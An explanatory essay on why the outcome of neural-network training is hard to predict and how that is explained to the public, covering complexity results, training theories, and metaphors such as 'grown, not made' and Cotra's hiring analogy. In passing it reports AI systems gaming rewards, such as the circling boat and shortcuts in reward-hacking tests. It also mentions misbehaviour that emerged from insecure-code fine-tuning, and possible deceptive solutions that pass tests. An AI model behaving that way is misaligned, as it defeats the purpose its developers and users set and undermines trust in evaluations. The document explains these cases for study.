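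These starting parameters turn the network into a kind of general-purpose computer. Programmers normally start from random numbers, and the theorem doesn't show that training from there is equally hard to predict.

### Wolfram's argument from small models

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues from experiments rather than proofs. He replaced the neural network with a grid of cells, each following one of two rules for turning black or white. The optimiser changed the rule for one randomly chosen cell and kept the change unless it made the result worse. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that lasted exactly 50 steps.

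A person can solve this by using the second rule at a single well-chosen cell. The search usually returned a complicated arrangement instead, which happened to last 50 steps. Other random changes led to other arrangements. Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated processes that happen to work. He expects these processes to be *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can find their outcome faster than by following every step.

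Wolfram infers irreducibility largely from how complicated the solutions look. The networks that add numbers on a clock face look complicated too, but researchers worked out their method from the parameters. Wolfram's grids are also tiny systems that learned by random changes instead of gradient descent, and he mainly discusses whether people can explain a solution, not whether they can predict which one training will return.

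Stephen Wolfram accepts that computationally irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple laws hold. The smooth curves of large training runs may be one such pocket. He doubts that such laws will reveal much about how the systems process information.

### Why ordinary training may be easier to predict

The usual reply to the mathematical results is that they describe the worst case. Researchers designed those problems to be hard, and few real problems contain a hidden clock and two logic circuits. An older theorem shows that deciding whether a network with two intermediate units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, but as *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) also points out, this doesn't make every network hard to train in practice.

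The simplex method generally works well, even though it can take exponentially many steps in the worst case when it uses Dantzig's rule. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng partly explained this gap by showing that a version of the method is fast on average after small random changes to the problem. Neural network training may also be far more regular than its worst case, because networks start from random parameters and learn from photographs and text rather than from examples chosen to build a circuit.

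No fast method can predict the result of every training run, provided that PSPACE contains problems with no fast solution, which is widely believed but unproven. For the kind of training that programmers do in practice, nobody has proved that prediction is either easy or impossible.

### Theories that bet on regularity

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers are already building a theory of training, which they compare to mechanics in physics. They think following every parameter of a practical system is "all but hopeless". They are more hopeful about studying simplified networks that people can solve exactly and broad quantities that follow simple laws.

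One kind of simplified network leaves out the nonlinear steps. In the smallest case, it multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, so only the product of the two weights affects the answer. Suppose the data contain a strong pattern, for which the correct product is 3, and a weak one, for which it is 1. Each pattern has its own pair of equal weights, with a starting product of 0.001. If the steps of gradient descent are extremely small, the product at time t is

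s / (1 + (s/0.001 − 1) × e^(−2st))

where s is the correct product and t is the number of steps multiplied by their size.

| Time | Strong pattern (correct product 3) | Weak pattern (correct product 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 |

Anyone can fill in the last row without calculating the earlier ones, so this is a shortcut. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found solutions of this kind for deep linear networks in 2014. The solutions work for suitable starting parameters and simplified data, and the networks can only learn weighted sums of their inputs. More realistic networks also often learn simple patterns before complex ones, but not on such an exact timetable.

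Very wide networks allow a different shortcut. With the usual starting values, each parameter changes less during training as the network gets wider, and at infinite width the parameters hardly change. The output then changes in fixed proportion to the change in each parameter, so training becomes a large linear regression. With squared errors and small steps, someone can calculate the final function by solving a set of equations, one for each training example. They can also predict quite accurately how many errors it will make on new examples.

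The theory works best for networks whose parameters hardly move during training. Programmers would rather not build these networks, because they keep the internal features they started with, whereas practical networks learn new ones and often need fewer examples as a result. Simon and colleagues show the difference by training a network of 200 intermediate units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights hardly moved, although the loss fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions used by the smaller network. The programmer chooses this multiplier, so she can predict which kind of training she will get.

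Some laws also hold for more realistic networks, including one about how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters. If the curvature in some direction is c and the step size is η, each step multiplies the distance to the lowest point in that direction by 1 − ηc. Once c exceeds 2/η, the optimiser overshoots by more each time. In experiments with three network designs on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed near it. With a step size of 0.02, a programmer can expect the largest curvature to settle near 100.

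In 2025, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues extended this work to the path the parameters take during training. They found that a smooth curve with a penalty for high curvature closely matches the whole path in realistic networks, for several optimisers. This holds when each step uses all the training examples, which is rarely practical for large models. Finding where the curve ends still requires following it from the start, so the result is more useful for explaining training than for shortening it.

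Other methods each predict one practical fact. *Opening the Black Box* (2024) describes a way to tell which starting conditions will let a deep network learn at all. It requires only brief training of small auxiliary networks, and the researchers tested it on small pictures of digits, clothes and objects. Developers can also use theory to choose the step size for a wide language model from experiments on narrower ones. But no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in scaling laws, so developers still have to measure them.

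*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that many parameter settings can give the same function. It compares regions of parameter settings by the quantity

n × L + λ × ln n

where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss in the region, and λ is smaller when more settings in the region work about equally well. The region with the lower total is favoured. Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 lower than region B, but its λ is higher by 5. With 1,000 examples, A gains 10 from its lower loss and loses 34.5 from its higher λ, so the theory favours B. With 10,000 examples, A gains 100 and loses 46, so the theory favours A.

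A sudden change in the kind of solution could therefore be predictable. But the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameter settings at once, and it applies to gradient descent only to the extent that gradient descent behaves like that learner. Simon and colleagues say that they and the researchers in this area are seeking the same sort of predictive theory with different tools.

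*Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) gives mathematical conditions for testing whether the future values of a few broad quantities in training can be predicted from their current values alone. In the linear example, someone who knows the current product can calculate all its later values without knowing either weight. Whether such quantities exist for models with billions of parameters is still an open question.

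### Every parameter, the whole function or one property

Some things about the result are harder to predict than others. Predicting every parameter is the hardest, because a difference in rounding can change them all. It is also usually unnecessary, since many different parameter settings give the same answers.

Predicting the function means predicting the model's answer to every input. This is sometimes possible even when the parameters are very different. Simon and colleagues cite an experiment in which image generators with different designs learned to produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. Someone who had trained one of them could have predicted the others' pictures without knowing their parameters. But a function also includes answers to unfamiliar inputs, and the separately trained copies of BERT disagreed most on those.

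Predicting one property can be easier still, because it may be the same for almost every solution training could return. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules, because pressure depends on the average effect of an enormous number of them. A model's loss is also an average, which helps explain why developers can forecast it.

A single property isn't always easy to predict, though. Fearnley and Savani study the problem of deciding whether one variable is part of the returned solution, and Chatziafratis and colleagues study the problem of deciding the sign of one weight. Each has a yes-or-no answer, but finding it can require every detail of the calculation. A property is easier to predict when small changes in training make little difference to it.

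Many of the properties people care about most are not averages of this kind. For example, whether the robot stops at the top of the stairs depends on one row of its table. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that existing theory often can't specify in advance when a network will work on new examples or remain reliable, and that there is no dependable general way to tell when an input is too different from the training data. Simon and colleagues expect their own theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, so they would combine it with research on the mechanisms inside trained networks.

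ARC is trying to estimate one such property, the probability that a model will fail catastrophically. Random tests can easily miss very rare failures, just as the robot's recordings can miss the landing, so ARC wants to calculate the probability from the parameters. This could show how a solution will behave in cases nobody has tried, but it would not reveal before training which solution the optimiser will return.

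So far, ARC has a method that estimates the average output of simple layered networks on random inputs more efficiently than running the networks on samples. The method works on average over networks with random parameters. Training gives the parameters structure, which can make the estimate wrong unless someone identifies that structure and accounts for it.

ARC plans to look for the structure as it forms during training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from the finished code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled like that, studying them afterwards would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the training might still know what was in them. The post's author admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued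 failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

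## How is this explained to people who do not program, and do the explanations work?

Someone who thinks that programmers wrote a chatbot's answers will find it hard to believe that those programmers can't predict them. Many people think something like this. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI. Mishra (2026) analysed the full dataset in *How do people think AI works?* and found that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but far fewer knew how they do it.

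| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How do AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text (the most accurate answer) | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does the AI do when someone asks it a question? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned (the correct answer) | 28% |
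| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A person in the background writes each answer | 6% |

Experience with chatbots made almost no difference to how people answered the second question. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database. Older people were more likely to think that programmers wrote the rules.

A developer who says that nobody knows why the system gave a certain answer will sound incompetent or evasive to people who hold these beliefs. If they think a chatbot looks up its answers, they will expect somebody to be able to find and correct the entry that caused a wrong answer. If they think programmers wrote the rules, they will expect somebody to be able to explain them.

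Some of the 45% may have a reasonable point, because many chatbots can search the web. *PatchLens* (2026), a study of how to explain language models to non-experts, avoids this problem in its quiz by specifying a chatbot with no web search or other lookup tools.

Other people make the opposite mistake and think that AI runs itself. The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, reports in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) that Americans tend to see AI as far more independent of people than it is. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites work by Rapp and colleagues on how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. Those with a background in computing, or a lot of practice, treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, and found it uncanny.

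People's own comparisons are also mixed. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected Americans' metaphors for AI, of which 10% were about brains, 8% about robots and 5% about libraries. Some people compared AI to a child who learns and grows.

An explanation therefore has to correct both the belief that programmers wrote the behaviour and the belief that the machine produced it without them. Correcting one belief can easily encourage the other.

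### "Grown, not made"

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar comparison in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* and credited it to his co-founder Chris Olah. Developers set the conditions for growth, as one would for a plant or a bacterial colony, but they can't predict the exact structure that results and have trouble explaining it.

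The most careful assessment of the phrase is Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*. A gardener chooses the soil, seeds, water and light, but doesn't control the growth itself. Engineers likewise choose the training data, the objective, the network's design and its starting parameters, but usually not the mechanisms that develop inside the network. Trott points out that people don't fully understand dark matter or anaesthesia either, but unlike the word "grown", those comparisons would leave out the fact that people create language models.

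The phrase covers two kinds of ignorance, since a gardener doesn't know exactly what shape a plant will take and can't explain most of what goes on inside it. The phrase is less useful for explaining why a finished system might do something odd on an unfamiliar input. Trott's main reservation is that people don't learn from it *what* engineers fail to understand. Engineers know the objective, the training procedure and the value of every parameter, but they often don't know which abilities will appear during training or which parameters produce them.

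To explain this, Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that engineers train to puff out certain patterns of exhaust fumes. It gets good at this, and to everyone's surprise it also learns to drive. The engineers can see every cog, but they don't know exactly which ones make it go forward or backward. In the end Trott prefers to say without a metaphor that engineers know what a model is trained to do, but not always why it ends up doing other things or how it does them.

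The comparison with plants is also misleading about prediction. Someone who plants a tomato seed knows that a tomato plant will come up, because the seed contains instructions that evolution has refined over millions of years. A network's random starting parameters contain no such instructions. Developers can also save copies of a model during training, go back to an earlier one and train it again under different conditions, which a gardener can't do with a plant. "Grown" may also lead people to think that a system keeps developing by itself after its release, although the parameters of many systems stay fixed until somebody trains them again.

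### "Found, not designed"

In *AI is found, not designed*, Elmore says people often ask her why anyone would program AI to be dangerous. She replies that nobody does. Engineers build a process that finds a program by searching through possible parameter settings for one that performs well.

"Search" is a better word than "grown" for explaining why programmers don't know which solution they will get, because people understand that someone can search for a thing without knowing what they will find. It also directly explains how a product can have a harmful feature that nobody put there.

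But Elmore describes training as a search of *all* the possible settings for the "smartest minds". Gradient descent tries only the settings along one path, as the robot's formula did in its four steps, and the settings it returns score well but are not necessarily the best. Calling every candidate a mind also assumes a lot about what networks are. The word "found" could lead a reader to think that the system existed before the company came across it, as a fossil does, when the company's choices of data and objective determined much of what the search returned. Engineers write the training code, so the claim in Elmore's subtitle that they don't program AI "at all" also goes too far.

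Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, considers natural selection basically the same process as gradient descent. Both improve something by small steps without a plan for the result, and both can produce features that nobody asked for. This is probably the most useful comparison for a reader who already accepts that eyes and wings can arise without a designer. But gradient descent differs from natural selection in that developers choose its objective and it calculates which way to change each parameter instead of depending on random variation. A reader who thinks of evolution as a struggle to survive may also conclude that every trained system must want to stay alive, which doesn't follow from the comparison.

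### Searching for programs and hiring an adult

Cotra describes the same search without mentioning minds. Her example of filling in a template for Tic-Tac-Toe strategies is the most accurate of these explanations because it separates what the programmer writes from what the search supplies. It conveys the first kind of ignorance, not knowing which solution will come back, but very little about opacity. It also takes longer to explain and requires some idea of what a program is. Gradient descent does not try every strategy, but readers may remember only the simplest version of the example, in which the computer does.

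Cotra uses a more vivid comparison in the essay that this account supplements. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can give the applicants a trial, but can't check their references. Some applicants want to help, some will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and some want the money. Applicants of all three kinds might do well in the trial.

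The child's problem illustrates the third kind of ignorance well: a test can't always show what a solution will do in a new situation. It also shows that an evaluator who knows less than the candidate is at a disadvantage. But the applicants are adults who had motives before they applied, while a network has none before training. People who argue about counting solutions disagree about whether training produces anything like the dishonest applicants. A reader who knows only the story of the child will probably think that question is settled.

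### "AI is not software"

*AI Is Not Software* argues that it is misleading to class AI as software, and compares language models to wedding photographs. Computers store and edit the photographs, but nobody thinks of them as software. If they come out badly, no programmer can fix the source code and run the wedding again. A language model isn't a set of written instructions either, so developers who want it to behave differently train it further or change how they prompt it.

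Readers of the essay objected to its title. One pointed out that a model's parameters are data, but a computer still needs software to use them, so it would be more accurate to say that some intuitions about software don't apply to all of it. Another argued that engineers can add backups for a learned component, as they do for unreliable parts in a car's steering. They can measure how often the component fails, check whether an input resembles the training data, and write ordinary code that takes over when the risk is high. The essay's defenders made a good comparison with human beings, who are made of chemicals, although chemistry is seldom the best way to explain why somebody was late for work.

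The slogan that AI isn't software helps correct the belief that programmers wrote the rules. It also conveys that these systems are opaque and lack a specification to test against. But taken literally it is false, and it could do some damage, because a manager who believes it may also believe that the usual duties to test AI, monitor it and limit what it can reach no longer apply.

### Animals, genies and tanks

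Training an animal is a more familiar way to get behaviour without writing instructions. A trainer rewards a dog with a biscuit for sitting and never sees the connections that change in its brain. The dog may learn to sit on command, or it may learn to sit only when it can see the biscuit.

In a famous real case from the early twentieth century, a Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, trained a horse called Hans to answer sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that Hans was watching his questioners and stopped tapping when they moved their heads slightly at the right number. He failed when he couldn't see them or when they didn't know the answer. Von Osten had rewarded correct answers, and reading people's movements earned the same rewards as arithmetic.

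Hans illustrates goal misgeneralisation about as well as CoinRun does, and people can follow his story without knowing anything about computers. Von Osten showed all three kinds of ignorance. He didn't know what his training would produce, couldn't see how the horse did it, and didn't expect the horse to fail when the questioner stood behind a screen. The risk is that people will imagine a system with an animal's feelings. A dog enjoys its biscuit, but the reward in reinforcement learning is only a number. Another difference is that trainers know a lot about dogs before they start, because all dogs have much the same instincts.

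The literal-minded genie, who grants the words of a wish and ignores its purpose, fits the boat that circled in a lagoon collecting points, because the researchers knew exactly what they had asked for and still didn't foresee what they would get. The comparison fits CoinRun badly, since the reward there was correct and the agent learned the wrong thing anyway. People who think of genies may therefore expect that a more carefully worded wish would solve everything. The optimiser that produced the circling boat had access only to the score, but they may also imagine that the system understood the intention and chose to ignore it.

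Teachers of machine learning have long told another story, about an army that wanted to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained a neural network on photographs with and without tanks. It perfectly sorted the pictures they had held back from training, but failed on new ones. Somebody noticed that the photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

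The events in the tank story may never have happened. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, collected versions of the story going back to 1992. They contradict one another on basic details, such as whether the network had learned to detect the weather or the time of day, and they usually give no source. Researchers did try to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in the 1960s. Branwen thinks the story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference whether something like the lighting might explain their results. Over the years, people seem to have retold his question as a finding.

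The skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks shows that the mechanism in the tank story is real. The classifier, or Clever Hans, is a better example to use, because a sceptical listener can easily dismiss the point if the tank story is repeated as fact. The tank story also makes the problem look like one silly oversight that a careful person would have caught by looking through the photographs.

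### Do these explanations change what people think?

Hardly anyone has checked whether these explanations work. Researchers have tested how the public responds to several ways of talking about AI, but none of the experiments below compared the words "grown" or "found" with a plain explanation of training. We therefore don't know whether either word helps people understand why programmers can't fully predict the result.

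Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They gave people in the United States seven or eight pages to read about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the readers got a text that described the system in human terms, and half got the same content in plainer words. For instance, the first group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the second that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

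The 815 participants in the final sample answered questions before and after reading, including one about who was most to blame when an AI system caused harm. Human-like wording had little or no immediate effect on their views. In a separate group, people's opinions did shift substantially after they read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, so a single sitting was long enough to change people's minds. Hou and colleagues caution that small effects might still build up over years of headlines.

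The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes larger experiments, run as three surveys of 7,867 American adults in all. Some participants read a short message, while a control group read nothing. Two of the messages explained that people choose the data, design the system, test it and interpret the results. Readers of these messages scored 4.4% and 6.2% lower than the control group on the belief that AI doesn't need humans, though only one of the two differences was statistically significant.

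The institute also tested metaphors, mainly to explain bias. Telling people that AI "echoes" the biases of society raised their agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by only 1.75%. A longer version, which added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, raised it by 6.5%. The added claim about power seems to have had more effect than the metaphor. In interviews, FrameWorks also tried comparisons with telescopes, steroids, credit scores and a saw.

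These results show that a short explanation can weaken the belief that AI runs itself, at least for a few minutes. The same messages might strengthen the belief that somebody designed its behaviour, since one of them describes staff who make sure the AI is "working as designed". The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) suggests telling people that AI "reflects the choices humans make". This is true of the robot's recordings and objective, but nobody chose its front weight of 0.195.

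FrameWorks also counts it as progress that people worried less about AI taking over after reading that it isn't conscious. This may make conversations about bias calmer, but it isn't evidence of better understanding. A system can do something its makers never intended without being conscious, as the boat in the lagoon did.

Other studies mostly measure opinions, not understanding:

- In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box.
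- *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk the least.
- Future of Life Institute (2025), whose authors work for an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reports that Americans who scored well on a test of AI knowledge were more in favour of strict regulation. People who merely claimed to be experts had views closer to those of low scorers.

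The last result doesn't establish that learning about AI changes anyone's politics, since people who already worry about AI may read more about it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a small poll that showed Americans various arguments for AI risk. The organisers found the results so confusing that they ran the poll four times.

A better experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could give one group the "grown, not made" explanation, another Cotra's search explanation and a third a plain description. They could then ask everyone whether the programmers could have listed the system's rules before training, whether they could read those rules afterwards, and whether people chose the data. An explanation that works should improve the answers to all three questions.

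### Does "grown" excuse the makers?

Critics complain that describing a learning system as "grown" makes an engineered product sound mysterious and lets the company that made it avoid responsibility.

The first has some merit. Engineers choose a network's structure, its training data and when training stops, and they can forecast its loss to within a fraction of a percent. People who think of a model as a strange organism may assume that its faults cannot be prevented. Yet simple precautions removed most of the shortcuts in Thaman's tests of reward hacking, and taking them did not require understanding the models' inner workings.

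Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, makes a point that bears on the second complaint, although he doesn't discuss the word "grown". He quotes a speech from the European Parliament that describes AI progress as a steady stream that surges forward and erodes boundaries, with nobody causing it. He argues that listeners can't sensibly discuss who should fix the problem if they don't hear who is responsible for it.

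Stone supports his view of metaphors with an experiment at Stanford, in which about 500 people read the same crime statistics. Readers tended to want more police when the text described crime as a beast, and leaned towards social reform when it described crime as a virus. Researchers have disagreed about how reliable this effect is. The experiment by Hou and colleagues is a more direct guide to language about AI, and it found no substantial effect on how readers ranked the responsibility of users, developers and the AI itself. It didn't test talk of growth, though, so the complaint remains a plausible guess about readers.

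Whether "grow" hides the company's role depends on the subject of the verb, which, as Trott notes, can be either the plant or the farmer. "The model grew new abilities" leaves the company out, while "the company grew a model and sold it without finding out what it could do" includes it. People who grow things are also held responsible for the results, as a brewer is for a bad batch of beer despite not directing the yeast.

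### Who answers for what nobody predicted?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) thought that learning machines raise a deeper problem, which he called the *responsibility gap*. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this is fair only if that person knows enough about the machine's behaviour to control it. But a learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict, even in principle, what it will do. It seems to follow that nobody is responsible. Society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

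The argument is weak where it moves from "she couldn't predict this" to "she had no control". The programmer whose robot falls down the stairs didn't know that it would drive off the landing. But she chose to train it instead of writing three rules, chose recordings that didn't include the landing, and let it loose in a building with stairs. She could foresee that a robot with no experience of stairs might handle them badly. Deborah Johnson (2015) gave a similar reply to the idea of a responsibility gap, arguing that whether anyone is responsible for such machines depends on arrangements that people make, not on how complicated the technology is.

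Before training, the programmer can't know which table the search will return. But by the time she releases the robot she has the table and can try all sixteen combinations of readings in a few minutes, so not having known the result in advance doesn't excuse her. If the robot has a camera, she can't try every input, but she can test many of them, keep the robot on one floor, or add a hand-written rule that stops it near stairs. If she chooses not to test, she is responsible for that choice, just as she is for the decision to train the robot.

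This reply doesn't cover every case. When researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, other experts rated the resulting misbehaviour as highly surprising. A company whose model had developed the same behaviour a year earlier might have tested it with reasonable care and still missed the problem. Blaming its staff for the harm seems unfair. A court might still make the company pay, just as the law often requires owners of dangerous animals to pay for injuries without proof that they were careless. Anyone who trains a model on such data today no longer has the same excuse, because they can read about the earlier result.

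Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after their makers sell them, because the factory tests then apply only to an earlier version. Even so, people decide whether to sell such a machine and can decide how often to retest it.

### An explanation built on the four-sensor robot

The following version takes about a minute to read aloud. It is meant to correct both mistakes by explaining first what the makers didn't choose and then what they chose.

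A small robot has four sensors that detect obstacles in front, behind and on each side. Its makers want it to stop at the right moments, but they don't write the rules for stopping. Instead, a person drives it around an office by remote control for an afternoon while a computer records what the sensors detect and whether the driver stops. The makers then have the computer try different sets of rules and keep one that matches what the driver did. Nothing came up behind the robot that afternoon, so some of the matching rules make it stop when someone walks up behind it, and others make it keep going. The makers never chose between them, and they may not know which they got until they test the robot. They did choose the recordings, the method and what to test, so they are responsible for those choices if the robot hurts someone.

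The biggest omission is opacity. This robot's rules would fit on a postcard, so its makers could read them. An explainer could add, in one more sentence, that a chatbot's "rules" are billions of numbers, and that its makers can look at every one and still be unable to tell what the chatbot will do.

The explanation also has the computer trying out whole sets of rules, whereas gradient descent starts with one setting and keeps adjusting it. It leaves out inductive bias, so a listener might think the choice between the matching rules is always pure luck. It also leaves out objectives that reward the wrong thing, and how much the makers do know beforehand, such as that the robot will stop for a wall if the driver always did. Nobody has tested whether the explanation works better than "grown, not made".
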